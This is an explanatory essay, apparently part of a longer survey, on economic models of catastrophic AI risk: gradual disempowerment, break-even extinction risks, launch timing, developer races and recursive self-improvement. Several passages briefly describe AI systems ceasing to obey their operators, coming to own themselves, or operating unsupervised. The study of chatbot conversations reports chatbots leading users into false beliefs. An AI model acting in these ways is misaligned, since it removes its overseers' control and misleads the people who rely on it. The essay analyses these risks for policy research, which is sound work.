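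A more basic criticism is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual accounts treat society as passive. They describe feedback that makes each loss worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. They also assume that much the same thing happens everywhere, although China, Europe and the United States have very different institutions. Jedlička expects people to react to what they believe AI will do, perhaps strongly enough to change AI's course before it has those effects.

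Some historical evidence supports this criticism. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios still needed them. The Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in England from 1811, had less success. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička acknowledges that revolts can fail and leave the existing order stronger. Resistance therefore makes a smooth decline less likely but doesn't ensure a good outcome, and it is more likely to succeed while strikes can still harm employers.

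### From lost influence to lost lives

The most important gap in the argument is the step from most people losing influence to humanity dying out. If every AI system obeys its operator, some people remain in charge. A few thousand owners and officials might rule over everyone else. That would be terrible, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that the owners would be under pressure too. AI would work too fast for them to supervise, and an owner who insisted on understanding every decision would lose business to one who didn't. Eventually some AI systems might in effect own themselves. The argument is plausible for a company fighting for market share, but less convincing for an owner who is content to be very rich or a government that can limit competition within its borders. People could also lose control if the systems stopped obeying, but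 that would be the ordinary alignment problem.

The owners could also easily afford to keep everyone alive. Paying 8 billion people $10,000 each a year would cost $80 trillion, about 70 percent of current world output. If output grew tenfold, it would cost only 7 percent, assuming food and land prices did not rise too.

Whether they would pay is a separate question. Rich countries currently give about 0.3 percent of their national income in foreign aid, much of it to people who have little bargaining power over them. The same share of a world economy ten times its present size would come to about $430 a year per person. The owners might give more to their compatriots, as countries do today, but people's survival would depend on what the owners chose to give.

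### What a study of chatbot conversations measures

Sharma and colleagues studied a different kind of "disempowerment" in a week of conversations with Claude from December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" if her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of this, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

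By this definition, a chief executive whom a chatbot has talked into a delusion is situationally disempowered even if she controls thousands of jobs, while a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is not, although he has almost no power. The rate of situational disempowerment in the study, whether low or high, is therefore not evidence of whether people will keep their bargaining power.

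Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who let AI make their judgments for them may work faster than people who don't, and so take over more of the work that shapes the economy and culture. They also found that moderate and severe risks in conversations that users had rated became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether this was because the AI had changed or because different people were submitting ratings.

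Better measures of gradual disempowerment would cover whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the role of AI in drafting laws and running security forces. Of these, only labour's share has a long record. In the United States it has stayed near 60 percent for about a century, so it gives little sign yet that disempowerment has begun.

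## Weighing the gains from faster AI against the risk of catastrophe

Slowing AI down would give people more time to protect their influence and developers more time to make their systems safe. It would also delay any benefits of the technology, including treatments for people who are dying now. Economists and philosophers have tried to estimate how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for these benefits. Their answers range from almost none to 97 percent, and a few assumptions explain most of the difference.

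### Money and years of life

To compare growth with extinction, economists convert both into expected lifetime welfare. They multiply a person's well-being in each future year by the chance that she is alive that year, then add up the results. Many also discount the future, giving later years less weight.

Economists infer the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use roughly that figure. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million works out to $250,000 per year of life, about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

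Extra consumption also loses value as people get richer, and economists use a number called γ (gamma) to describe how quickly. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being stays below a fixed ceiling however much people consume.

### When to stop

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Society should keep using the AI as long as

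δ × v < g.

Jones illustrates the rule with made-up risks. Suppose growth is 10 percent and the risk is 1 percent a year. With v at 6, the risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should carry on. If the risk is 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, and society should stop at once.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. At an annual risk of 1 percent, society should stop when v reaches 10. If γ is 1, v reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold, and the chance of extinction by then is 33 percent. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, with a 57 percent rise in consumption and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

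The rule also implies that people with different incomes will disagree about how much risk to accept. Someone in a poor country gains more from extra consumption than a rich American does, so she may reasonably accept a larger risk.

### A break-even calculation

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society either uses AI and accepts a one-time risk of extinction or never uses it. Take γ = 2 and set today's consumption at 1. Well-being in a year with consumption c is then 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can't exceed 7. Each later year counts about 2 percent less than the one before, 1 percent for discounting and 1 percent for the chance of having died. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI, lifetime welfare is

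7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325.

If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, lifetime welfare would be 7/0.02, or 350. If x is the risk of catastrophe, the gamble breaks even when (1 − x) × 350 = 325, so society should refuse any risk above 7.1 percent.

Now suppose that AI also halves the yearly death rate, so people live for 200 years on average. Lifetime welfare rises to 7/0.015, or 467, and the break-even risk rises to 30 percent. Extra years of life don't run into the ceiling that limits the value of extra money. Jones finds these break-even risks:

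| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 1 or below, any chance of survival would justify a gamble on infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1. If he is right about γ, most of the case for taking a large risk depends on medical advances.

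The high figures in the table therefore hold only if longer lives require the dangerous AI. If safer, specialised medical AI could halve the death rate anyway, the break-even risk for 10 percent growth at γ = 2 would be about 4 percent instead of 29 percent. Jones acknowledges that the gamble also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### How much safety is worth buying

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

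The right amount also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline, the chance of extinction after ten years is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives optimal spending of between 5.9 and 29.5 percent of GDP. The highest figure comes from counting the welfare of one future generation, which the baseline ignores.

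Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs, however, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or the spending did too little to reduce it.

One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, about 40 percent of what the four biggest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Nobody knows whether safety researchers could use that much money well. Jones's figures for the effectiveness of spending are assumptions, and they affect the result as much as the value assigned to a life does.

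### Starting slowly in order to learn

Society may learn how dangerous a technology is while it waits to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. In their example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of eventually causing a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils' education.

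Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. Sectors should therefore adopt the technology in order of danger, starting with the least dangerous. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

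A better technology should spread more slowly here because it could do more damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. But a better technology should spread faster in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, no sector should adopt the slower-growing technology for about 18 years. Part of the delay comes from their assumption that the new technology is at first no better than the old. An AI system that was already much more productive would justify an earlier start.

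Private firms adopt AI too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with some of the most damaging uses. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy.

A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems. A uniform tax can delay AI adoption in every sector, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt it. Suppose a disaster would cause annual damage worth four times a sector's output, and the sector's firms would bear half of that damage. In the example with slower growth, the right tax starts at about 71 percent of output and falls to about 30 percent after 20 years without a disaster. If separate taxes are impractical, a government can bar AI from the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer track record and allow it in the others. The European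 Union's AI Act similarly sets stricter rules for uses such as critical infrastructure and policing.

In this model, people learn at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. But the economist Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that regulators may discover some harms only through real use. Faster adoption would then reveal those harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if firms can still switch back. This is a good reason to let some hospitals try an AI system that reads scans, but regulators could learn a lot before every hospital used it.

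### When faster growth is safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress can reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Their argument depends on separating state risk, which comes from living with a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to the next level. State risk accumulates over time, so passing through a dangerous level quickly reduces it.

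Suppose the world spends ten years at one level, with a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and the step to the next level adds 2 percent. The total risk is about 7 percent, or about 4.5 percent if the world moves on after five years instead. Staying at the first level forever would be riskier than either, since the yearly risk would add up to 39 percent over a century.

Growth can also make people willing to pay more for safety, because richer people value their lives more and miss the money less. The world may therefore be in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would shorten that period.

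But moving faster can also make the transition more dangerous. If making the transition after five years meant less testing and raised its risk from 2 to 5 percent, the total risk would be 7.5 percent, and the slower path would be safer. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument therefore works best for dangers that AI could help reduce, such as engineered diseases, and less well for the danger of losing control of AI.

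Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the two kinds of risk to find the best time to launch. Let s be the yearly risk from everything else, and let r be the rate at which safety work reduces the one-time risk from AI. Waiting pays until the AI risk has fallen to about

p = s / (s + r).

If humanity faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk from other dangers, and safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, humanity should wait until the AI risk falls to about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes nearly 30 years.

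### The case against delay

An individual's yearly risk of dying from everything else is far higher than 0.1 percent, because people die of old age and disease. About 170,000 people die every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), therefore compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

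He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk of extinction x up to 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. His later models, which allow for safety progress, discounting and the possibility that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, make the choice less extreme. In most cases, the best delay is still only a few years. It is longest when the initial risk is very high, or when safety progress is moderate, since a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and nearly useless if it is very slow.

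Bostrom finds that it is often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Researchers could learn much more by testing the finished system than by studying weaker ones. This assumes that the developer can contain the system during the pause. The break-in at Hugging Face makes that less certain.

Bostrom's models also overstate the harm from a short delay. To match an average of 40 remaining years of life, he assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. The actual rate is only about 0.75 percent, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are still young. If safety work reduces the AI risk by 10 percent a year, Binder's formula gives a launch threshold of 20 percent risk at Bostrom's death rate and 7 percent at the actual one. So if the AI risk starts at 20 percent, people alive today should want to wait several years rather than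 launch at once.

Rivals can make waiting less useful. Suppose a careful developer could launch now with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, or wait two years and launch with a 5 percent risk. Suppose also that a careless rival, whose launch would carry a 40 percent risk, might launch first if the careful developer waits. Waiting is then safer only if the chance of the rival launching first is below about 14 percent. A rule that made both developers wait would avoid this problem.

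Even a common rule could backfire, according to Bostrom. Governments might exempt military projects, cheat in secret or build an oppressive system to enforce the rule. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms could accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. A pause that came too early might also discredit a later, more useful one. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, but since Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are, they don't show that a pause would do more harm than good.

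### What people disagree about

The largest disagreement is over how much weight to give future generations. If superintelligence would save everyone who would otherwise die, delaying it by a year would mean about 62 million more deaths. Someone who counts only the lives of people alive today should accept that delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. But if humanity could last another million years, a year's delay loses only a millionth of that future, so someone who gives future people equal weight should accept it for a reduction of just 0.0001 percentage points.

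The discount rate matters almost as much. At 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5 percent as much as a year of life now. Applying that rate to Bostrom's simplest case lowers the limit from 97 to about 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future.

A lower discount rate doesn't always favour caution, however. In Jones's case of infinite wealth with γ at 2, discounting less lowers the break-even risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI doubles them. The 91 percent figure is so high partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster. If the number of births is constant instead and there is no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the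 certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would reject.

The value of delay also depends on how much people learn about safety in the meantime, as in Gan's race model. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree about a pause if one expects rapid safety progress and the other expects none.

Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, they would still have to decide who may take the gamble. Unlike a heart patient, who can refuse surgery, people can't opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, and Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. But age doesn't determine people's views. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom says he is 58 and finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

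### Society's choice and a company's

A company will usually choose differently from society, however much weight society gives to the future. By Jones's method, a 1 percent chance of extinction costs Americans alone about $34 trillion. The same risk costs a developer worth $1 trillion an expected $10 billion, about 0.03 percent of the Americans' loss. Valuing the lives of ten directors at $10 million each would add only $1 million to the developer's expected loss.

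Nordhaus found that innovators in general keep only 2.2 percent of the benefits of their innovations. Even if the company kept no more than that, it would count a share of the gains about 75 times as large as its share of the losses.

Executives who fear for their own lives might not be cautious enough either. Binder points out that selfish people should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an executive would launch at any risk below 20 percent. He would launch immediately if a new technique cut the risk from 40 to 15 percent, although humanity might do better to wait until the risk was 1 percent.

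Jones considers it almost certain that AI companies left to themselves will make choices that are bad for society, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would make faster development more expensive, but a company that expected to gain enough from finishing first would pay it and keep racing.

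## What an economic analysis of advanced AI risk has to include

The models of the tradeoff between growth and catastrophe treat the size of the risk as fixed, but the risk depends on how fast developers race. Their speed depends in turn on how much they expect firms to save on wages and on what limits voters will demand. A full analysis would work out the risk, the speed of development, the expected savings and the limits together.

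### Eight connected parts

| Part | What it takes in | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Spending on chips, researchers and data, plus AI's own help with research | What AI can do at each date, and at what price |
| Risk | Capability, safety work and speed | The chance and size of a disaster at each level |
| Developers | Funding, rivals' speed, the prize for leading and the loss share | Speed, safety spending and release dates |
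| Adoption and supervision | Capability, price and liability | How much work AI does, how much of it nobody checks, and revenue for developers |
| Wages and ownership | The work AI does and who owns the computers | Incomes and tax revenue |
| Politics | Incomes, lobbying money and the state's need for its citizens | Which laws can pass and survive |
| Valuation | Risks, incomes and lifespans | A ranking of possible outcomes |
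| Policy | That ranking and what politics allows | Taxes, limits and rules that change the other parts |

The connections matter because a policy aimed at one part changes the others. In the Layoff Trap example, a tax cuts automation from 61 to 35 percent of tasks. If AI sales fell in proportion, developers would lose about 43 percent of their revenue from automating those tasks and have less to spend on their next models. Losing that revenue might slow the race, or it might make a developer short of cash more reckless. The Layoff Trap model doesn't include AI developers, so it can't predict which would happen.

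### When AI does AI research

The capability part contains a feedback loop that could change all the other parts of the analysis. AI helps researchers improve AI, and the improved AI helps them more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this loop must be for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any more researchers or computing power.

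Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find a way to train an equally capable model with less computing power. Better algorithms lead to more capable models, which help to find still better algorithms. But each improvement also tends to make the next one harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself only if

r × u × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort. Capability is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The variable u is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on that index, and c is the number of points gained for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of efficiency.

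Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and they estimate c at about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. This is because tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, and if each point raised research effort by 15 percent, 7 points would roughly triple it. That is the increase developers have needed to triple efficiency again.

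The best available estimate of u is only 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is 9 percent a point. At that rate, a year's 7 points would multiply research effort by about 1.85, and progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and chips.

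This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain growth estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

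The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and u has probably been rising.

Sales create another feedback loop, because a better model brings in more money to spend on computing power for the next one. Acceleration requires the loops' combined strength to reach 1, and AI's help with research currently contributes a little under 0.6 (9 percent times 6.5). By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the sales loop could contribute the rest if each point of capability also raised spending on computing power by 6 or 7 percent. Nobody has measured this effect on spending. The sales loop would also be slower, because data centres take time to build.

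Even a strong loop can run into a bottleneck. Suppose that training a model takes two steps, each costing $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. If that step became free, training would still cost $50 million, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also end a growth spurt.

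They also think AI progress is likely to accelerate first on narrow tasks that are easy to check, such as writing code, and later on messier work. If so, wages and employment could look normal while the risk grew quickly, giving voters little warning. The race between developers could also intensify. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A developer that believes this has more to gain from each month's lead, just when it has less time to test each model.

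### Nine challenges for economists

In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set out nine "Grand Challenges" for economists: growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics, the flow of information, AI safety, well-being and the transition to a new kind of economy. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they count AI as transformative if it raises productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average.

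Most of these challenges fit into the eight parts, but three expose gaps. Geoeconomics is about how countries use economic strength against each other. Governments can also race to build AI, cut off a rival's supply of chips or take over a developer, so the analysis has to include them as players. Information flows matter because voters and regulators can respond only to what they know, and AI can bury useful information under misleading content. Transition dynamics matter because a developer can release a model in a day, but a legislature may need years to respond, and much of the harm could happen in between.

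An earlier draft of the agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes races between researchers who want to advance their careers, between companies, and between countries. A common rule for companies in one country would not affect the race between countries. The agenda does not treat how closely firms supervise AI as a separate challenge, which is a serious omission when so much of the risk comes from delegation.

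An online guide for economists, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, follows one path through the connections. Growth affects inequality, which affects how people vote and what regulations politicians adopt. Those regulations affect the race between developers, and the race can end in catastrophe. The guide also lists open questions, including these:

- An employer who doesn't know everything an agent might do can often do best by paying it a fixed share of what it produces. The proof assumes that no action can badly hurt the employer. What contract is best when an AI agent could do catastrophic harm?
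- A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't withdraw it later. What kind of liability would make the developer count the harm in advance?
- How concentrated does an industry have to be before its political influence protects it from competition for good?

The guide suggests that catastrophic outcomes get little attention partly because economists prefer to study trade-offs, so papers about extremes are harder to publish.

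### What existing models leave out

| Model | What it works out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Capability and the spending behind it | Risk, rivalry, supervision, wages, politics |
| Gan | Risk, developers' choices, a common rule | Supervision, wages, politics |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Risk, developers' responses to each other | Adoption, wages, politics |
| Tsoy | Safety spending by developers and deployers, liability, standards | Catastrophe, rising capability, wages, politics |
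| Pinter | Adoption, verification, wages, a shared risk | The race between developers, politics |
| Korinek and Suh | Wages as AI takes over tasks | Risk, developers, politics |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Automation, lost income, taxes | Risk, developers, politics |
| Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr | Automation, inequality, revolt and repression | Accidents, AI developers |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Learning about risk, adoption by sector, taxes | The race between developers, wages, politics |
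| Jones (2023) | The value of growth against extinction | What causes the growth and the risk |

None of these models connects the race between developers to both wages and politics. GATE, which the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, goes further than most by linking spending on computing power to automation and economic growth, but it leaves out catastrophes and elections.

Leaving things out of a model is often sensible. Fudenberg and Koh could explain when restraint survives because their model has only two developers and a few other components. Omissions become a problem when someone uses one of these models to choose a policy whose main effects it leaves out.

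### What climate economists gained by joining the parts

Climate economists faced a similar problem, because separate studies of crops, oceans and power stations could not show what one more tonne of carbon dioxide costs the world. In the early 1990s, William Nordhaus built DICE, a model in which the economy produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming damages the economy. Linking these steps makes it possible to estimate that cost, and American agencies have used such estimates to judge rules for cars, power plants and appliances.

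The equivalent for AI might be the expected harm from developing it one month faster. Gan's "value of a month" is an early attempt, but it covers only the danger of losing control.

Joined models can also make guesses look like measurements. In the 2016 version of DICE, 3 degrees of warming costs 2.1 percent of world income and 6 degrees costs 8.5 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman's damage curve gives almost the same loss at 2 degrees, about 1 percent, but 50 percent at 6 degrees. Nobody has observed a modern economy after 6 degrees of warming, so we can't tell from data which curve is right. American administrations have put the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide at anything from about $1 to $190, mostly because they chose different discount rates and disagreed about whether to count harm abroad.

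A model of AI risk would have even weaker data, and errors compound when estimates are multiplied together. If a result is the product of five numbers that could each be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 32. Even if the errors were independent and partly cancelled out, it would typically be wrong by a factor of almost five.

Surveys can't fill this gap. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts gave competition between AI developers or states a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue. This figure isn't ready to put into a model. Saeri and colleagues warn that it summarises beliefs and is not a calibrated frequency. Their definition of catastrophe also counts either a million deaths or a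 financial loss of $100 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths would be a hundred times worse than that loss, so one probability covers disasters of very different sizes.

A combined model could still help compare policies and find which uncertain input matters most. If a common rule did better than an audit under nearly every plausible set of inputs, a government could choose the rule without knowing the chance of catastrophe.

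### The missing data

Governments and markets already publish many of the indicators that Brynjolfsson and colleagues want to track, such as wages, interest rates and energy prices. The figures that matter most for risk are mostly inside companies:

- Safety spending by company. Developers could report it and outside auditors could check it. They would first need a shared definition, because work that makes a coding agent more reliable for customers could count as either safety or product development.
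- Near misses. Developers usually learn of these first, but they have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet. American pilots report theirs to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. A neutral body could do the same for AI.
- Independent measures of research automation. The public now relies on companies' own accounts, such as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI agents. Outside evaluators could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.
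- Unsupervised use. Companies that host AI agents can count what the agents do, but only the firms using them know whether a person checked. The Census Bureau could add that question to its survey of AI adoption.

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power developers use to run AI for their own research. Without that figure, they can't tell how quickly research effort is growing.

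### Whether growth is the wrong goal

A more basic objection, which better data would not answer, is that the economy has the wrong goal. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI is unlikely to serve human wellbeing if it comes from an economy that pursues endless growth. Companies seeking growth and profit have reasons to race. Greater efficiency may not help the environment, because people tend to use more of something when it gets cheaper.

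O'Neill and colleagues work in post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should stop treating higher GDP as a goal and instead aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits, without maximising any single measure. For AI, they propose capping energy and computing power and favouring tools over agents that act on their own. They would also turn the leading developers into non-profits or move development to an international laboratory modelled on CERN.

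They also favour guaranteeing everyone a job over paying a basic income, because work provides meaning as well as money. An analysis that counted only lost wages would leave out the loss of meaning. They compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs most exposed to automation, according to 2013 estimates, tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. With estimates from 2023, that pattern weakened or even reversed.

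Growth economists can reply that GDP isn't their goal either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat output as one indicator of welfare, which also depends on health, happiness and meaning. In Jones's model, giving up AI is sometimes the best choice even when AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year.

They can also point out that richer countries usually do better on the things post-growth economists care about. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow (2016) built a measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. Across countries, its correlation with GDP per person was 0.98. Yet by the same measure, France had 92 percent of American welfare with only 67 percent of American income, which supports O'Neill and colleagues' view that GDP is a poor target for countries that are already rich.

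The standard reply to environmental concerns is to tax the damage and let the economy grow in cleaner ways. Britain's economy has grown by about 80 percent since 1990 while its greenhouse gas emissions have roughly halved, although the emissions figure excludes those from making imported goods. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that such progress can keep up with explosive growth from AI. They support pollution taxes but also want firm caps, which would hold however fast the economy grew.

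O'Neill and colleagues' explanation of the race is less convincing. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons without needing a profit motive, and OpenAI began as a non-profit. Changing who owns the developers could weaken the race, but the developers could still compete for prestige or military advantage. A binding cap on every developer's computing power would do more. A country could adopt one without giving up growth in the rest of its economy, and much sooner than it could replace its economic system, which matters if AGI is as close as O'Neill and colleagues believe.

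They also say that macroeconomic models of AI focus on automating labour and leave out wider social and environmental effects. This complaint is easier to act on because some ecological models already include those effects. Economists could use these models to test AI scenarios even if they don't accept the case against growth.
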